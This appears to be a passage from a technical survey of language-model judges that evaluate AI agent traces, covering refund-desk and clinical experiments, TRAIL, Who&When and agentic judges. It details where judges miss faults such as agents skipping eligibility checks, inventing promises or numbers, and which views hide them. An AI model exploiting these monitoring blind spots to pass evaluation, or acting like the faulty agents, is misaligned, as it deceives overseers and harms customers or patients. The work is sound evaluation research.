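A better prompt, a stronger model or a vote among even a hundred different judges changes how judges reach a verdict, but they still see the same material for a faulty run as for the matching correct one. Any of these changes may lead judges to reject more faulty runs, but they will then reject the matching correct runs equally often.

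Paired discrimination measures this directly. The experimenter makes each faulty run from a correct one, shows the judge both separately, and counts the pairs in which it rejects only one of them:

Δ = (pairs with only the faulty run rejected − pairs with only the correct run rejected) / all pairs

Suppose a judge evaluates 100 pairs of runs. It rejects only the faulty run in 40 pairs, rejects only the correct run in 5, and gives both runs the same verdict in the other 55. Its paired discrimination is 0.35. A judge that rejects every run or passes every run scores 0.

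The argument predicts an average of zero over many pairs, though individual pairs can still receive different verdicts by chance. It doesn't cover judges that can gather their own evidence, or faults that alter the view even slightly.

### The refund-desk experiment

Mohammadi tested this in August 2026 with the simulated refund desk described at the start. A script produced correct runs in six scenarios. The customer was due a full refund in one and a refund minus a restocking fee in another. In the other four, the agent had to escalate the case because the return window had expired, the item was non-refundable, the order belonged to someone else, or the shop had already refunded it.

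A program inserted each fault by changing one step in a correct run and replaying the tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment, so the tool results came from the environment and not from the experimenter. The full set of 400 traces had 100 correct runs and 50 runs with each of six faults.

The two main judges used the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, and the same written procedure. The reply-only judge read the customer's request and the final reply, and its prompt included the instruction that not seeing the steps was not evidence of a failure. The step judge read every thought, tool call and result, with instructions to check each step in order. The table gives each judge's failure recall, with paired discrimination in parentheses.

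| Inserted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Skips the eligibility check | No | 74% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
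| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |

The reply-only judge rejected 33 of the 100 correct runs, and the step judge rejected none. With only 100 correct runs, the step judge's actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Paired discrimination covers 251 of the 300 faulty runs, because Mohammadi had not judged the correct original for the other 49.

### Why 34% to 76% recall was not detection

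In all 151 pairs where the fault left the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty and correct runs and gave both the same verdict, confidence score and explanation. These pairs include the refunds for an unauthorised amount. The judge flagged three-quarters of those refunds, but it also flagged the correct runs paired with them.

This recall came from a tendency to reject certain replies, even in correct runs. Among the correct runs, the judge rejected 13 of 17 full refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee, and 10 of 16 escalations for orders already refunded. It rejected none of the other 50 escalations. An agent can skip the eligibility check before a refund only in a scenario where a refund is due, so that fault appeared only with replies that the judge often rejected anyway. The two faults with 34% recall could occur in any scenario, including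 the three where the judge passed every correct run.

Comparing the judge's recall with its overall false-alarm rate still overstates how well it detects faults. The judge rejected 109 of the 200 runs whose fault left the reply unchanged (54.5%) and 33% of the correct runs. The difference of 21.5 percentage points arises only because the faulty set contained more refunds, and pairing each faulty run with its own original removes it. Balanced accuracy would have the same flaw here, since it also compares the two groups as a whole.

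Mohammadi also separated faults that led to a wrong outcome, such as an incorrect refund, from faults that didn't. The reply-only judge's recall was 84% on the first group and 45% on the second. The 84% overstates how well it detected faults, because 55 of its 105 rejections in that group were of runs whose replies had not changed. Paired discrimination was 0.39 for wrong outcomes and 0.05 for the rest, and all of it came from the two faults that changed the reply.

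The recall figures were also unstable. In October, Mohammadi reran the reply-only prompt with the newer version of the serving software mentioned earlier. Recall on the four faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, and the judge rejected 23 of the same 100 correct runs instead of 33. Paired discrimination was zero both times, so the judge could not detect these faults with either version, but a developer who tracked only recall might have concluded that it had become worse at detecting them.

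### Separating the view from the instruction

The two judges also had different instructions, so the comparison above doesn't show how much of the step judge's advantage came from its wider view. Mohammadi tested every combination of view and instruction with the same model, and published his predictions beforehand. He added the 41 correct originals that he had not judged before, so every faulty run was now paired with its original.

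| View | Instruction | Correct runs rejected | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

No instruction helped the judge find a hidden fault when it could read only the reply. The −0.01 comes from one pair out of 200 and reflects slight randomness in the software. The false alarms also stopped once the judge could see the steps, which suggests it had been rejecting correct runs because it couldn't confirm them.

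Once the judge could see the steps, the instruction affected what it caught. When told to judge the reply, it still caught all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or paid an unauthorised amount. But it caught only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product code and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. Neither of these last two mistakes affects the money or the reply, so a judge focusing on the reply had less reason to mention them.

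### Where seeing every step wasn't enough

The invented promises are a different test, because both judges could read the false sentence in the reply. Mohammadi used four such sentences. The step judge caught all 8 runs in which the agent claimed to have credited a €10 voucher as an apology. It caught only 1 of the 42 runs with the other three, in which the agent claimed to have dispatched a replacement, cancelled a subscription or arranged for a courier to collect the item.

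The reply-only judge missed these because it couldn't check what the agent had done. The step judge could see that no tool had dispatched anything or booked a courier, so its misses are due to shallowness, which the next section examines. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts from the step judge did not help. In 32 of the vote's 42 misses, none of the three verdicts rejected the run.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the same full view and step-checking instruction, but rejected 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one. Its failure recall was 99%, the highest of any judge in the study, but its paired discrimination was −0.01. It made some use of the traces, since it named the faulty step in 222 of its 297 correct rejections. It seems to have picked out a suspicious step in each run and then rejected the run whether or not that step was wrong. Mohammadi tried only one prompt with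 this model, so the prompt may partly explain the result.

### The same test on clinical records

In November 2026, Ghafouri applied Mohammadi's paired design to agents that look up laboratory results, record vital signs and order treatment. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs, most by real agents and the rest scripted, and made 416 faulty copies of them. The eight types of fault included a wrong patient, a tenfold change in dose, a skipped laboratory check, and a reported value that contradicted the record.

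Six open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters judged the runs with access to progressively more information. The table shows their average results when prompted to check each step.

| View | Correct runs rejected | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Plus tool calls | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
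| Plus the record system's responses | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The first row confirms the argument for faults that leave the answer unchanged. Judges who saw only the answer also couldn't detect faults that changed it, so passivity is a wider problem than the argument proves. For example, if an agent reports a potassium level of 3.1 when the record says 4.1, both numbers are plausible, and the judge needs the record to tell which is right. For misreported values like this, adding the record system's responses raised paired discrimination by 0.64.

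Adding the agent's reasoning to the judge's view made no difference overall, but it lowered paired discrimination for misreported values by 0.18. The inserted fault sometimes put the false value in the reasoning as well, which may have made that value more convincing. Changing only the instruction shifted paired discrimination by at most 0.10.

Conventional grading programs can have the same blind spot as language models. The clinical benchmark's own program checks the agent's answers and orders, but not whether the agent first looked up the required laboratory result. It passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped this lookup. The language-model judges rejected 95% of those runs when they could see the full trace.

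### Judges with and without the trace in AgentLTL

Both experiments used faults inserted on purpose. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) judged the mistakes that agents made on their own. AgentLTL is a language for writing rules about traces that a program can check, such as "the agent must search before it answers". In one part of the July 2026 study, agents had to find where a function or class was defined in one of 16 Python projects.

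An agent can answer such a question by reading the code or from memory, and the two answers may be identical. Elkoussy and Perez wrote a grounding rule to tell them apart. It accepts an answer only if every file path, function name and identifier in it appeared in a file that the agent opened. They then ran two versions of a judge built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 1,917 traces:

- The trace-aware judge read the question, the tool calls with their results, and the answer. It decided whether the trace supported every claim in the answer.
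- The trace-blind judge read only the question and the answer. It decided whether the answer was correct.

The trace-aware judge, DeepSeek, agreed with the grounding rule on 77.6% of traces, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. Because both rejected most answers, they would often agree even if their verdicts on individual traces were unrelated. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the rule accepted 20.9%. If each had accepted answers at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791, or about 75.4% of traces. Kappa is therefore (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or about 0.09. A judge that rejected every answer without reading it would have agreed with the rule on 79.1% of traces, slightly more than DeepSeek did.

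The results for individual agents show the same effect. With the default prompt, the judge and the rule agreed on 97.8% of the traces from Qwen3.5-397B, but the rule accepted almost none of that agent's answers. They agreed on only 53.9% of the traces from the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, where the rule accepted about half of the answers.

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treated passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient for accepting an answer. Their totals show that passing wasn't necessary. The judge and the rule agreed on 77.6% of traces, which is possible only if both accepted about 2.5% and both rejected about 75%. The judge must also have accepted another 4% that the rule rejected, which is more than half of all the answers it accepted. It was stricter than the rule overall, but it also applied a different standard. The study has no human labels for whether each trace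 supported its answer, so it can't show whether the judge or the rule was right.

The study also can't show how much the trace helped, because the two judges answered different questions. The trace-blind results do show when a judge can do without the trace. With the default prompt, about half of Qwen3.5-397B's answers were correct, but among those the trace-blind judge approved, 87.5% were. The judge probably remembered the layout of some of these projects. For Qwen3.5-9B, about 11% of all answers and 11.5% of approved answers were correct, so the judge's approval was almost no guide to correctness. Even when it remembered a project well, the trace-blind judge could not have known whether the agent had opened the file or guessed.

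### How far the results apply to real runs

Mohammadi's judges were small, and a stronger one might do much better on the invented promises or on runs that stop early. But even a larger judge can't detect a fault that doesn't change what it is shown. In Ghafouri's study, all six judges scored between −0.04 and 0.04 when they saw only the final answer, and between 0.67 and 0.81 when they saw the full trace. The smallest, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.67 with the full trace, so a model of that size doesn't necessarily reject everything as Llama 3.1 8B did. Neither study tested the leading commercial models.

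A more serious objection is that inserted faults differ from natural ones. Mohammadi's program inserted faults so that two-thirds of them would leave the reply unchanged, but real agents may fail in more visible ways. To check, he had Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 refund requests. The eight-rule checker found problems in 13 of the runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early.

On these natural runs, the step judge lost its advantage. The reply-only judge rejected 11 of the 13 failed runs and 18 of the other 47, a difference in rejection rate of 46 percentage points. The step judge rejected 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47, a difference of 38 points. The step judge had caught 44 of the 50 inserted early stops, where the reply was always "I am looking into this and will get back to you", but it missed 7 natural ones in which the agent's reply read like a finished resolution.

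This is weak evidence in favour of reply-only judging. There were only 13 failures, and 10 of them involved orders that the shop had already refunded. In the first experiment, the reply-only judge had already rejected 10 of the 16 correct runs in that scenario. Every natural run in the scenario failed, so there are no correct natural runs for comparison. The checker also can't detect repeated lookups or invented promises, so some of the other 47 runs may have been faulty. The step judge rejected 4 of those runs, all of which contained a repeated call.

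A judge may also be unable to interpret a visible sign of a fault in the reply. When Mohammadi inserted faults, the reply still stated the authorised amount even if the agent had refunded a different one. His real agent stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. If it had refunded €120 instead of the authorised €108, the reply would have stated €120, but a judge that had never seen the eligibility check still couldn't detect the error.

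How often an evaluator misses natural faults by checking only part of a run depends on the task and on what counts as a fault. Ghafouri's benchmark program passed 587 unmodified runs, and a stricter checker found a problem in only 9 of them (1.5%). In all 9, the agent correctly decided not to place an order but never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. The benchmark program examines the agent's orders as well as its answers, so a judge that reads only the final answer would miss more.

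Elkoussy and Perez found a much higher rate, with 49.7% of Qwen3.5-397B's answers correct but failing the grounding rule under the default prompt. Some of these failures are minor, because an answer fails even if the agent saw the right file in a directory listing but never opened it. A correct guess may be good enough when the question is where a function is defined, but an agent that guesses a patient's laboratory result in a hospital puts the patient at risk even when the guess is correct.

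## Shallowness, or overlooking evidence in the trace

A judgment is shallow when the judge doesn't use decisive evidence that a careful person finds in the same view. Mohammadi's step judge was shallow when it passed runs whose replies made false promises, such as the one about the cancelled subscription. A wider view, which fixes passivity, wouldn't have helped because the judge already had the whole trace.

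A judge may also miss a fault because it lacks knowledge that the task requires. For example, it may read the dose in a medication order correctly but fail to identify it as ten times too high. Giving it the safe range would fix that verdict, but wouldn't help a judge that had overlooked the dose.

Unlike leniency, shallowness can produce errors in either direction. A judge that overlooks a false promise passes a bad run, while one that overlooks the eligibility check in step 4 may reject a good run for skipping that check. An experimenter can check for shallowness by asking the judge a direct question about the same trace, such as "Did any tool cancel a subscription?" If the judge answers correctly, it had the evidence and was able to use it.

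### Finding every error in a trace

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, May 2025) gave judges complete agent traces and asked them to list every error. The benchmark has 148 traces containing 1,987 spans, which are recorded operations such as model calls or tool calls. In 117 traces, agents answer research questions from the GAIA benchmark. In the other 31, an agent fixes software bugs from SWE-bench.

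Annotators with debugging experience spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trace. They marked 841 errors in 575 spans and recorded each error's location, category, supporting evidence and impact. Many of the errors are minor. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the total, and the researchers encouraged some of these by giving the coding agent extra rules, such as a limit on how much text it could print.

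*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) explains two of TRAIL's measures. Location accuracy is the share of flagged spans that contain an annotated error. Joint accuracy is the share of reported errors that match an annotation in both span and category. For example, a judge might report one error in each of four steps of a refund run. If three of those steps contain annotated errors and the judge names the right category for one of them, its location accuracy is 75% and its joint accuracy is 25%.

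Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight original judges, had a joint accuracy of 18.3% on GAIA traces and 5.0% on SWE-bench traces. The table compares these scores with later results.

| Judge | GAIA: location | GAIA: joint | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace (May 2025) | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| AgentCompass, several stages (September 2025) | 65.7% | 23.9% | 25.0% | 5.1% |
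| GPT-5.4, whole trace (May 2026) | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, separate checks (May 2026) | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

*AgentCompass* (2025) describes a commercial system that analyses traces in several stages. The last row shows Madvil and colleagues' own system, which checks each span separately and adds some checks of the whole trace. It scores highest of the four by a wide margin. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the evaluation method, rather than the model's ability, was limiting judges' performance.

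The comparison with GPT-5.4 supports them, because the model is the same in both rows, but part of the gain may have little to do with detecting errors. About 29% of all spans contain an annotated error, so under the scoring rule above, a judge that picked spans at random would have a location accuracy of about 29%. GPT-5.4 scored 7.0% on SWE-bench traces. Yet its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for naming the categories of error in those traces was 0.504, while the best 2025 judge scored 0.232. It may have detected many errors and then cited the wrong span. A whole-trace judge must copy each span's long identifier exactly, while software that checks one span at a time already has the identifier.

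The rule also ignores errors that the judge never reports, so a judge that reported only one obvious error per trace could score 100%. The 82.3% and 86.0% are therefore evidence that the flagged spans usually contained errors, but not that the system found most of the errors. Madvil and colleagues, who work for the evaluation company Deepchecks, also used a language model to translate their system's findings into TRAIL's categories, a step the other judges did not have.

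Some of the misses in TRAIL aren't cases of shallowness either, but of passivity, because the judge couldn't read the part of the trace that contained the error. The average GAIA trace is about 287,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and the longest is 7.5 million, but even the judges with the largest capacity could read only about a million.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

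A harder task is to find the one error that made a run fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the judge names that step. In runs with several agents, agent accuracy counts a verdict as right if the judge names a step by the responsible agent, even if it is the wrong step.

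The Who&When benchmark introduced this task in May 2025 with failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) compares three ways of using a judge: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that contains the mistake. The ranges below cover four test conditions.

| Method | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
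|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0–29.1% | 4.2–19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1–55.2% | 3.5–13.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0–35.2% | 7.0–25.5% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1–51.7% | 6.9–24.0% |

Reading the whole log worked best for finding the responsible agent, while going step by step generally worked best for finding the right step. On one of the two sets of logs, the whole-log judge found the right step less often than random guessing would. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports best overall results of 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

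Later papers have reported higher step accuracy. For example, AgenTracer, a specially trained model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed larger general models. But *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, October 2026) showed that a method may score high without reading the trace. On the paper's traces of airline and retail agents, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

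The last-step rule works because most of these agents failed by giving up. Suppose a refund agent transfers a customer to a human colleague when it should have issued the refund. No single action made the refund impossible, so by convention the label marks the step where the agent gave up, usually the last one. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs to look for an action after which the correct steps could no longer reach the goal. They found one in only 66 runs (11.1%), and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

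They propose reporting a method's lift, which is its accuracy minus that of the best rule based on position alone. If always naming the last step would be right in 67% of runs, a judge that finds the right step in 70% has a lift of only 3 points. The methods they tested had no lift on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

Even a low lift doesn't prove that a judge overlooked the evidence. If a refund agent misreads the policy in step 3 and pays the wrong amount in step 5, a judge that names step 5 has found a real error but misjudged its cause. That verdict is wrong under step accuracy, just as it would be if the judge had missed both errors.

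### Scoring planned tool calls

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, August 2026) tested judges on a narrower task. Five language models read a user's request and wrote the sequence of tool calls they would make. No tools were run, so these are plans rather than full traces. Six judges scored each plan on whether it used the right tools, arguments and order, and whether it covered the whole request. Each score was 0, 0.5 or 1.

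A program scored the same plans by comparing them with a correct sequence. Alignment is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's score and the program's. For example, if the program gives the order of the calls a 1 and the judge gives it a 0.5, alignment on that measure is 50%. The study covers 3,808 records and 321,648 evaluations. Each judge scored plans both with and without the correct sequence in its prompt.

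Alignment fell as requests became harder for every combination of judge and planning model. For example, when GPT-5.4 judged plans by Llama-3.3-70B without the correct sequence, its alignment fell from 95.2% on easy requests to 84.6% on hard ones. Not all of this decline is due to shallowness, because the researchers made requests harder by making them vaguer while keeping the same correct sequence. Even a careful reader might be unsure which tools a hard request called for.

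Verma and colleagues conclude that all six judges reach the same ceiling of 77–82% on hard requests without the correct sequence, but their results range from 69.0% to 84.6%. The judges scored within about four points of one another on any one model's plans, perhaps because their prompt made full marks the default. A judge that gave full marks to everything would have an alignment equal to the planning model's average score. Making half marks the default raised alignment by at most 1.0 point for three of the planning models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest.

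Seeing the correct sequence lowered average alignment for some judges, by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges followed the sequence too closely and marked down plans that used a different order but would still have worked. As a check, they gave Gemini the correct sequence for a different request. On hard requests, its alignment was 78.9% with either the right sequence or the mismatched one, and 84.6% with no sequence.

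This result fits the paper's explanation poorly. If Gemini had compared each plan closely with the sequence in its prompt, a sequence for another request should have lowered its alignment much further. Including a sequence seems to have made Gemini harsher, whatever the sequence contained. A judge that does no better with the correct sequence than with an irrelevant one is shallow. The two results may match exactly only by chance, though, because Gemini scored 82.2% on the same hard requests with the correct sequence in the paper's main results.

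The program's scores are sometimes wrong too. A human annotator who checked 120 hard records agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores overall but only 82.5% of its scores for arguments, mainly because the program penalised extra arguments that the tool allowed.

### Checking a single requirement

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) provides a better test of shallowness. A judge reads an agent's output and one rubric criterion, then decides whether the output meets it. The researchers removed criteria that a reader couldn't settle from the supplied material. Two groups of people then labelled all the cases and agreed on 90.4% of them, so people could usually find the evidence.

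The benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 cases about research reports, which are single answers averaging 7,100 tokens, and 843 about traces of coding agents, averaging 49,400 tokens. The best judge of reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the best judge of coding traces, GPT-5.4, had 89.4%. Human labels averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on traces when compared with the final agreed labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as a trained annotator. Other judges were much worse on traces. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, scored 89.8% on reports and 74.0% on coding traces.

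Peng and colleagues examined wrong verdicts from several leading judges and found two main errors. One is partial satisfaction, in which a judge treats evidence for part of a requirement as proof of the whole. In their example, a coding assistant has a hidden instruction to protect secret keys and not to mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses but cites the rule. The criterion requires the assistant not to reveal its hidden instructions. The judge marks the criterion as met because the assistant kept the key secret, even though the reply revealed the rule.

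The other error is requirement expansion, in which the judge adds conditions that the criterion doesn't contain. On the refund run, it might reject a correct reply for not quoting the returns policy when the rubric required only the right amount. The judge may have found all the evidence but misread the criterion. GPT-5.4 often made this error on coding traces, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 more often overlooked missing steps.

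These three judges shared 20.6% of their errors on coding traces, which Peng and colleagues call surprisingly low. If this is the share of all errors made by either judge in a pair, independent judges of similar accuracy would share only about 7%, so the errors are still correlated. Earlier studies of judging panels also found correlated errors.

### Possible causes

Researchers most often blame long inputs for overlooked evidence. On TRAIL, location accuracy fell as traces grew longer, with a correlation of −0.38. But a long trace may also come from a harder task with subtler errors, so this doesn't show that length was the cause. The Who&When comparison is closer to an experiment, because judges had higher step accuracy on the same logs when they read them one step at a time. That method also makes the judge decide about every step, though, so either change could explain the gain. Adding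 harmless steps to the same faulty run would test the effect of length by itself.

Experiments more strongly support the idea that judges try to check too many criteria at once. Peng and colleagues gave six judges the same outputs and criteria, but varied the number of criteria in each request. On coding traces, every judge became less accurate with four or five criteria per request, often by more than 10 points. On the shorter reports, the changes were small and mixed. Several criteria per request therefore seem to matter mainly when the judge must search a long trace for each one. The experiment used about 170 coding cases, so the exact drops in accuracy are uncertain.

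Judges may also focus on the outcome and neglect the steps. In Mohammadi's experiment, a judge with a full view of the trace found more of the harmless procedural faults when told to check each step. Changing the instructions had much less effect on Ghafouri's clinical judges, so the size of the effect depends on the judge or the task.

The last proposed cause is that judges decide first and compose their reasons afterwards. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) tested this on pairs of summaries, one written by a language model and the other assembled by an older program from sentences in the source. Judges compared each pair with no labels, with correct labels, with swapped labels, with an official-looking but meaningless badge, and with swapped labels followed by the correct ones.

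Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels in comparisons and, where the verdict stayed the same, measured whether the explanation changed to suit the new labels. They report that labels and badges substantially influenced the judges' verdicts and explanations. A judge's explanations are not a reliable account of the text if they credit the same summary with different qualities depending on its label.

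The test doesn't show when the judge made its decision, or that a judge overlooks errors in a trace because it has already decided. The judge may have reached the same verdict for different reasons each time, and explanations also vary between identical requests. Verma and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that written reasoning can contribute little. Turning it off changed one judge's alignment by at most 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. But more reasoning did help o3 on TRAIL, raising its score for naming error categories from 0.264 at low effort to 0.296 at high effort, and OSReward's judges also gained slightly.

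### One question at a time

The most direct remedy is to split the judgment into narrower questions. For the refund run, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Turn the written procedure into separate questions. Did the agent verify the customer before looking up the order? Did it check eligibility before paying? Did it refund exactly the authorised amount? Does a tool result support every claim in the reply?
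2. Send each question in its own request, along with the complete trace.
3. Ask the judge to list the relevant steps and quote the decisive words before it answers.
4. Use a program to check that each quotation appears in the step cited.
5. Fail the run if the answer to any required question is no.

In the example with the false subscription claim, the judge has to list the claims in the reply to answer the fourth question. It can cite the payment tool's result in step 5 for the refund, but it has nothing to cite for the cancelled subscription. The original judge had the same trace but could give its verdict without looking for a source for the subscription claim.

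*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang et al., 2025) tested a version of this approach on TRAIL's GAIA traces. It used separate judges for logical consistency, efficiency, plan quality, adherence to the plan, choice of tools, and correctness of tool calls. Repeated messages were removed so that long traces would fit in the judges' input. On 59 test traces with 281 annotated errors, the specialised judges together found 95% of the errors and correctly located 86%. A single judge with TRAIL's prompt found 55% and correctly located 49%.

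The gain was largest for low-impact errors, of which the specialised judges found 81% and the single judge 23%. For high-impact errors, the figures were 100% and 79%. The specialised judges also received one or two labelled examples, so not all of the improvement came from splitting the questions. Giving the single judge a description of how the agents worked together also helped. It raised the share of errors the judge could locate from 31% to 49%, although the number it found rose only from 151 to 154.

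The study doesn't measure how often the judges flag correct steps. Jia and colleagues report each judge's precision, which ranges from 88% for tool calls to 37% for plan quality, but these figures match calculations based only on the 281 annotated errors. A "false positive" is therefore a real error that belonged to another judge's criterion. A set of judges that flagged every step would also find 100% of the errors, so an evaluator should test specialised judges on correct runs before relying on them.

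Asking for separate scores in one prompt is cheaper, but the results are less consistent. In AgentJudgeBench, a form with a score and a reason for each criterion raised one judge's alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form verdict when both prompts included the correct sequence. With another judge and planning model, the form raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones.

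Tapwal and colleagues' remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, also makes the judge cite evidence before deciding. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and can't change them later. It scores the summaries from the notes alone, then ranks them. Labels influenced these judges much less than judges that gave an immediate verdict. Tapwal and colleagues tested the method only on summaries, so its effect on traces is unknown. It could also backfire, because a judge that leaves the false promise out of its notes can't correct the omission when it scores the run.

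Checking that a judge's quotations are accurate doesn't guarantee a sound verdict either. A judge might correctly quote "refund issued" from step 5 as proof that the agent followed the procedure, although the quotation doesn't show whether the agent checked eligibility first. Repeating the question helps only with errors that vary between runs. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote improved accuracy, mostly within the first three to five votes, but more votes couldn't correct errors the judge made consistently.

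Giving a judge stricter instructions can't safely replace asking it separate questions. When Peng and colleagues told judges to require explicit and complete proof, accuracy on coding traces rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B but fell by 9.2 points for Kimi K2.6.

Separate requests also use more tokens, because the judge reads the whole trace each time. Checking five criteria separately on a 49,400-token coding trace means reading about 247,000 tokens, not counting repeated votes.

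### What splitting a trace loses

An evaluator can read less by splitting the trace as well as the questions. Madvil and colleagues' system checks each model call and tool call separately. For a tool call, for example, it checks whether the call achieved its purpose or returned an error. If any check fails, the system marks the run as failed and reports the step and the reason.

On the refund run, a judge that sees only step 5 could catch a badly formed payment request, but it couldn't verify that €120 was the right refund without the authorised amount from step 4. The judge for each part of a split trace therefore needs the customer's request, the written procedure and a record of facts from earlier steps. If the evaluator leaves one of these out, that judge becomes passive.

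Some faults don't appear in any single step. When an agent skips the eligibility check, every step it did take may look correct. Two refund calls may each be valid but together pay the customer twice. In the Who&When results, judges that read step by step showed a similar loss of context and were much worse at identifying the responsible agent than judges that read the whole trace at once.

Madvil and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that had to find two numbers in a YouTube video and made them up. Annotators had marked four errors in the trace. Checks of individual steps and checks of the whole trace both found the invented numbers. Only the step checks found a badly formed tool call, and only the whole-trace checks found the poor search results and the agent's repeated failed attempts. The complete system therefore uses both kinds of check.

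*AutoJudge* uses a language model to decide how to divide the work. The model reads a trace and a list of error types, then writes specialised judges and a final judge that combines their findings. For long traces, the judges can work from a summary and look up individual steps in the original. *AutoJudge* reports that the resulting judges match or outperform fixed ones on several benchmarks, including when they work from summaries.

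A summary of the refund run might include only that the agent issued a refund and replied to the customer. The judge would have no reason to look up the reply and would miss the false claim about the subscription. An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping the final reply, every payment and every tool error word for word, and shortening only the rest.

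## Whether judges that can use tools do better

An agentic judge can query a database, open a file or visit a web page before giving its verdict, so it can get evidence that a passive judge doesn't have. Whether its verdicts are better also depends on how it uses that evidence.

### How an agentic judge works

You and colleagues describe the process as a loop:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(s_T)

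Here sₜ is the information available to the judge at step t, starting with the task, the trace and the judge's instructions. The judge's policy π chooses a check aₜ, and an outside source Ω, such as a database, returns a result oₜ. The update u adds oₜ to sₜ. After the last step, T, the function g turns the accumulated findings into the verdict ŷ.

The database migration in *Grounded but Not Immune* shows the loop at work. An agent had to add 200 customer records to an existing table, and it claimed to have done so. A judge with access to the database proceeded roughly as follows:

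1. Choose a check. The judge decides to count the new rows.
2. Run it. The database returns 200.
3. Record the result. The judge notes that the number is right.
4. Decide whether to continue. A correct count doesn't show that the records themselves are correct, so the judge returns to step 1. It checks that the new customer numbers run from 60 to 259, that required fields have the right values, and that several records match the source data.
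5. Give the verdict. The judge passes the run with a stated confidence of 0.99.

The trace alone might not show a failure here. If the agent never committed the change, the database would discard the new rows when the session closed, and only a later query would reveal the loss.

The case for agentic judges depends on two premises, that a judge with tools can fetch evidence the trace lacks and that it will then follow that evidence. Either premise could fail without the other, and researchers have tested them in different ways.

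### The first study

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea with a test on coding agents. The researchers wrote 55 small AI development tasks, such as training a model and saving its results, and divided them into 365 requirements. Three open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o, had 30 minutes for each task. The best two met about 29% of the requirements when a requirement counted only if its prerequisites were also met, and each completed only one task in full.

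Three experts graded the work, which took them about 58 hours. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, so all three debated for another 28.5 hours to reach a consensus. The agentic judge matched this consensus about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for a judge without tools. The agentic judge's grades were also closer to the consensus than the experts' initial grades were.

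The 70% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because the agents failed most requirements. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts about 63% of the time if each requirement were judged on its own, and about 79% if a requirement also counted as failed whenever its prerequisites did. The agentic judge's agreement rate was higher than both figures.

Zhuge and colleagues report that their judge cut the time needed for human grading by 97.72%, from 86.5 hours to about two, and the cost by 97.64%. A judge that only reads, without using tools, costs even less. The study also covers only one kind of work and agents that are now old, so it is better evidence that the approach can work than of how well it works in general.

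### AJ-Bench

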